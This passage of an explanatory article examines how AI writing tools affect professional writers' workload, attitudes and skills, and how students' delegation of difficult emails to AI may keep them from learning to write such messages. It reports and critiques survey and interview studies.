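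Several writers spend time "humanizing" AI text, as they call it. They write better prompts, correct the output, adjust its tone and remove signs that AI wrote it. Others say that employers and clients assume AI has made writing faster and therefore now expect more work from them.

For communications staff, the harder change may be in what colleagues send them. A product manager who wanted an item in the company newsletter might once have sent rough notes, and the editor would have asked about anything missing. Now the manager can send four finished paragraphs written with AI. The editor has to work out which claims the AI added, and may need to ask the same questions anyway. Other recipients of workslop face the same problem, but repairing text is the editor's official job, so colleagues can easily overlook the extra time it takes.

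It's uncertain how much paid work this creates. Chin and colleagues cite earlier Upwork research that found growing demand for services that include supervising, reviewing and correcting AI output. It also found that simple tasks done with AI became more common but paid less. In Chin and colleagues' own data, AI-generated written content made up a smaller share of AI-related work in 2025 than in 2023. A copywriter who learns to prompt well may therefore be unable to replace lost assignments by selling AI-written copy.

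### Seeing AI as a rival, a collaborator or both

Varanasi and colleagues studied whether writers' attitudes to AI are related to how they work. They asked participants how far they saw AI as a rival and, separately, how far they saw it as a collaborator, because someone can see it as both. Of the 403 writers, 146 fell into a group that scored high on both.

Each number in the table shows how many standard deviations higher an outcome was when one attitude was one standard deviation stronger and the other was held constant.

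| What writers reported | AI as rival | AI as collaborator |
|---|---|---|
| Reshaping their own tasks | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Changing their working relationships | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Effort put into skills overall | 0.23 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Effort put into writing skills | 0.21 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Productivity | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.31 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.19 |

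Writers who saw AI as a rival reported putting more effort into their skills, while those who saw it as a collaborator felt more productive and satisfied. Writers who saw it as both reported the most effort, though not clearly more than those who saw it only as a rival. Those who saw it only as a collaborator reported the highest productivity.

Varanasi and colleagues conclude that collaborating with AI leads to long-term skill deterioration and that a balance of both attitudes is best. The first claim goes beyond their results. Seeing AI as a collaborator was not associated with effort on writing skills, and it was associated with slightly more effort on cognitive skills such as critical thinking. The four groups of writers also didn't differ significantly in the effort they put into writing skills. The survey measured effort, not ability, and a writer with 20 years' experience may practice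 less without losing skill.

The advice to combine both attitudes has a different problem because it relies on a survey conducted only once. Seeing AI as a rival may make writers practice more, but writers who already care a great deal about their craft may be the ones who resent AI. Likewise, people who are doing well at work may find it easier to see AI as a partner. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations. Employers could also influence both attitudes and outcomes, since 59 percent of the writers who scored high on both attitudes worked where policy encouraged AI. Differences between occupations seem less important, because adjusting for role and industry barely changed the results.

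Varanasi and colleagues recruited people with full-time writing work, which excluded the writers AI may have hurt most, such as those who had lost all their clients. To learn whether attitudes matter, researchers would have to follow the same writers for several years, including those who leave the profession, and judge samples of their unaided writing.

### How students learn to write a difficult email

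Beginners who delegate their writing to AI may never acquire the skill that professionals risk losing. Ren and Cho (2026), in *Delegating Before Learning*, interviewed twelve students at North American universities about their messages over the previous six months. Counting each combination of recipient and channel, such as emailing a particular instructor, the students used AI for 62 of 80 combinations involving teaching or administrative staff, but for 6 of 30 involving other students. They wanted to sound professional, couldn't take back a sent email, and often doubted their own writing.

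Ren and Cho then compared two models of how a student writes to an instructor, for example to ask for an extension. In the unaided model:

1. The student works out what to ask for and writes a draft.
2. The student checks whether the message is clear, professional and right for the relationship.
3. If something seems wrong, the student looks for an example, a template or an old email to see how others handle it.
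4. The student revises the draft, having learned something to use next time, and repeats the check until the message seems right.
5. A good reply makes the student more confident about writing the next one.

In Ren and Cho's model of writing with AI, a student types a request such as "ask my professor for an extension" and gets a full email. The student checks whether it looks AI-written and whether it sounds like them, then perhaps deletes a sentence or fills in a name. Because the student can simply delete a sentence that seems wrong, they have no reason to work out what would have been right. A good reply from the professor makes the student more confident in the chatbot. Ren and Cho conclude that AI removes the loop that builds writing skill, and that students who doubt their writing delegate it and so miss the practice that would reduce their doubt.

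The argument is plausible, but the two researchers themselves call it a hypothesis. This part of their work draws on six of the twelve interviews, and they didn't test anyone's writing or follow students over time. The interviews support the first step, since students named low confidence as a reason for using AI. The researchers inferred from the models that delegating then keeps students from improving.

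The comparison is also between two extremes, the heaviest AI use Ren and Cho observed and an unusually diligent student working without AI. Some of Ren and Cho's students only had AI correct text they had written. Without AI, many people who aren't sure how to write to a professor probably copy a friend's email, change the name and learn little from it.

Accounts from some of the professional writers fit the hypothesis better than the survey's numbers do. Because AI could fill the gaps, a few had stopped working on skills they considered weak, and one business writer spent less time learning new ones. If that is common, AI would most discourage people from practicing the skills they most need to improve. The decline in short freelance jobs could add to the problem, because new copywriters can learn the trade on assignments like a 300-word company profile.

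### Thinking by writing, and learning from AI

Drafting can also be how people work out what they think. The economist Brian Jabarian told HR Brew's *Beyond workslop* that he writes many of his emails to think with friends rather than to communicate with them. Having AI write them would mean "taking away my thinking process", he said. Companies that automate one task may not realize that another depended on it.

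The leave request to Dana shows how this can happen even in a routine message. An employee writing it may get to the phones, realize that nobody will be there to answer them, and ask Sam. An employee who instead gives a model the prompt "Ask my manager for a week off in April" can send a polite request without noticing the problem. The prompt that listed the dates, the Hartley figures and Sam's name required nearly all the same thinking as writing the email. So delegation removes thinking mainly when the user also leaves the content of the message to the model, and it removes little from a meeting reminder, which takes little thought anyway.

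AI might help people learn to write. In the loop that Ren and Cho describe, an unaided student learns by finding a good example, and a chatbot can supply one in seconds, adapted to the situation. It can also explain why a sentence sounds rude, which a template can't do and a busy colleague may not want to do. This could matter most to second-language writers and others who have no one to ask. But students learn more from an example when they can compare it with their own attempt. If they have struggled with the opening sentence, they will probably notice how the chatbot's version handles it. If they asked for the whole email, they may only check whether it looks acceptable.

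Some tools and employers already encourage people to write first. Skillsoft, a training company, teaches its employees to use AI more for feedback than as a ghostwriter, such as by asking it what their chief executive would criticize in a draft. Ren and Cho cite a study by Julie Hui and Michelle Sprouse in which students had more confidence in their own writing after using software that guided them through a message instead of generating it, though greater confidence doesn't necessarily mean greater skill. Matt Poepsel of the hiring platform Predictive Index told HR Brew that, when giving feedback, AI tends to avoid tension where a person could deliver the criticism tactfully.

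Ren and Cho doubt that better design will be enough, because people choose a tool one message at a time. A student who needs to request an extension tonight will usually prefer a finished email to a lesson. Ren and Cho suggest that universities teach professional writing directly, since students may no longer learn it through daily practice.

Under their model, people who delegate heavily should also still recognize a good email but become worse at writing one. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning new employees to get full AI drafts, AI feedback on their own drafts, or no AI for six months, and then having everyone write a difficult email unaided. If the feedback group did best and the full-draft group did worst, the harm would come from skipping the first attempt rather than from AI itself.
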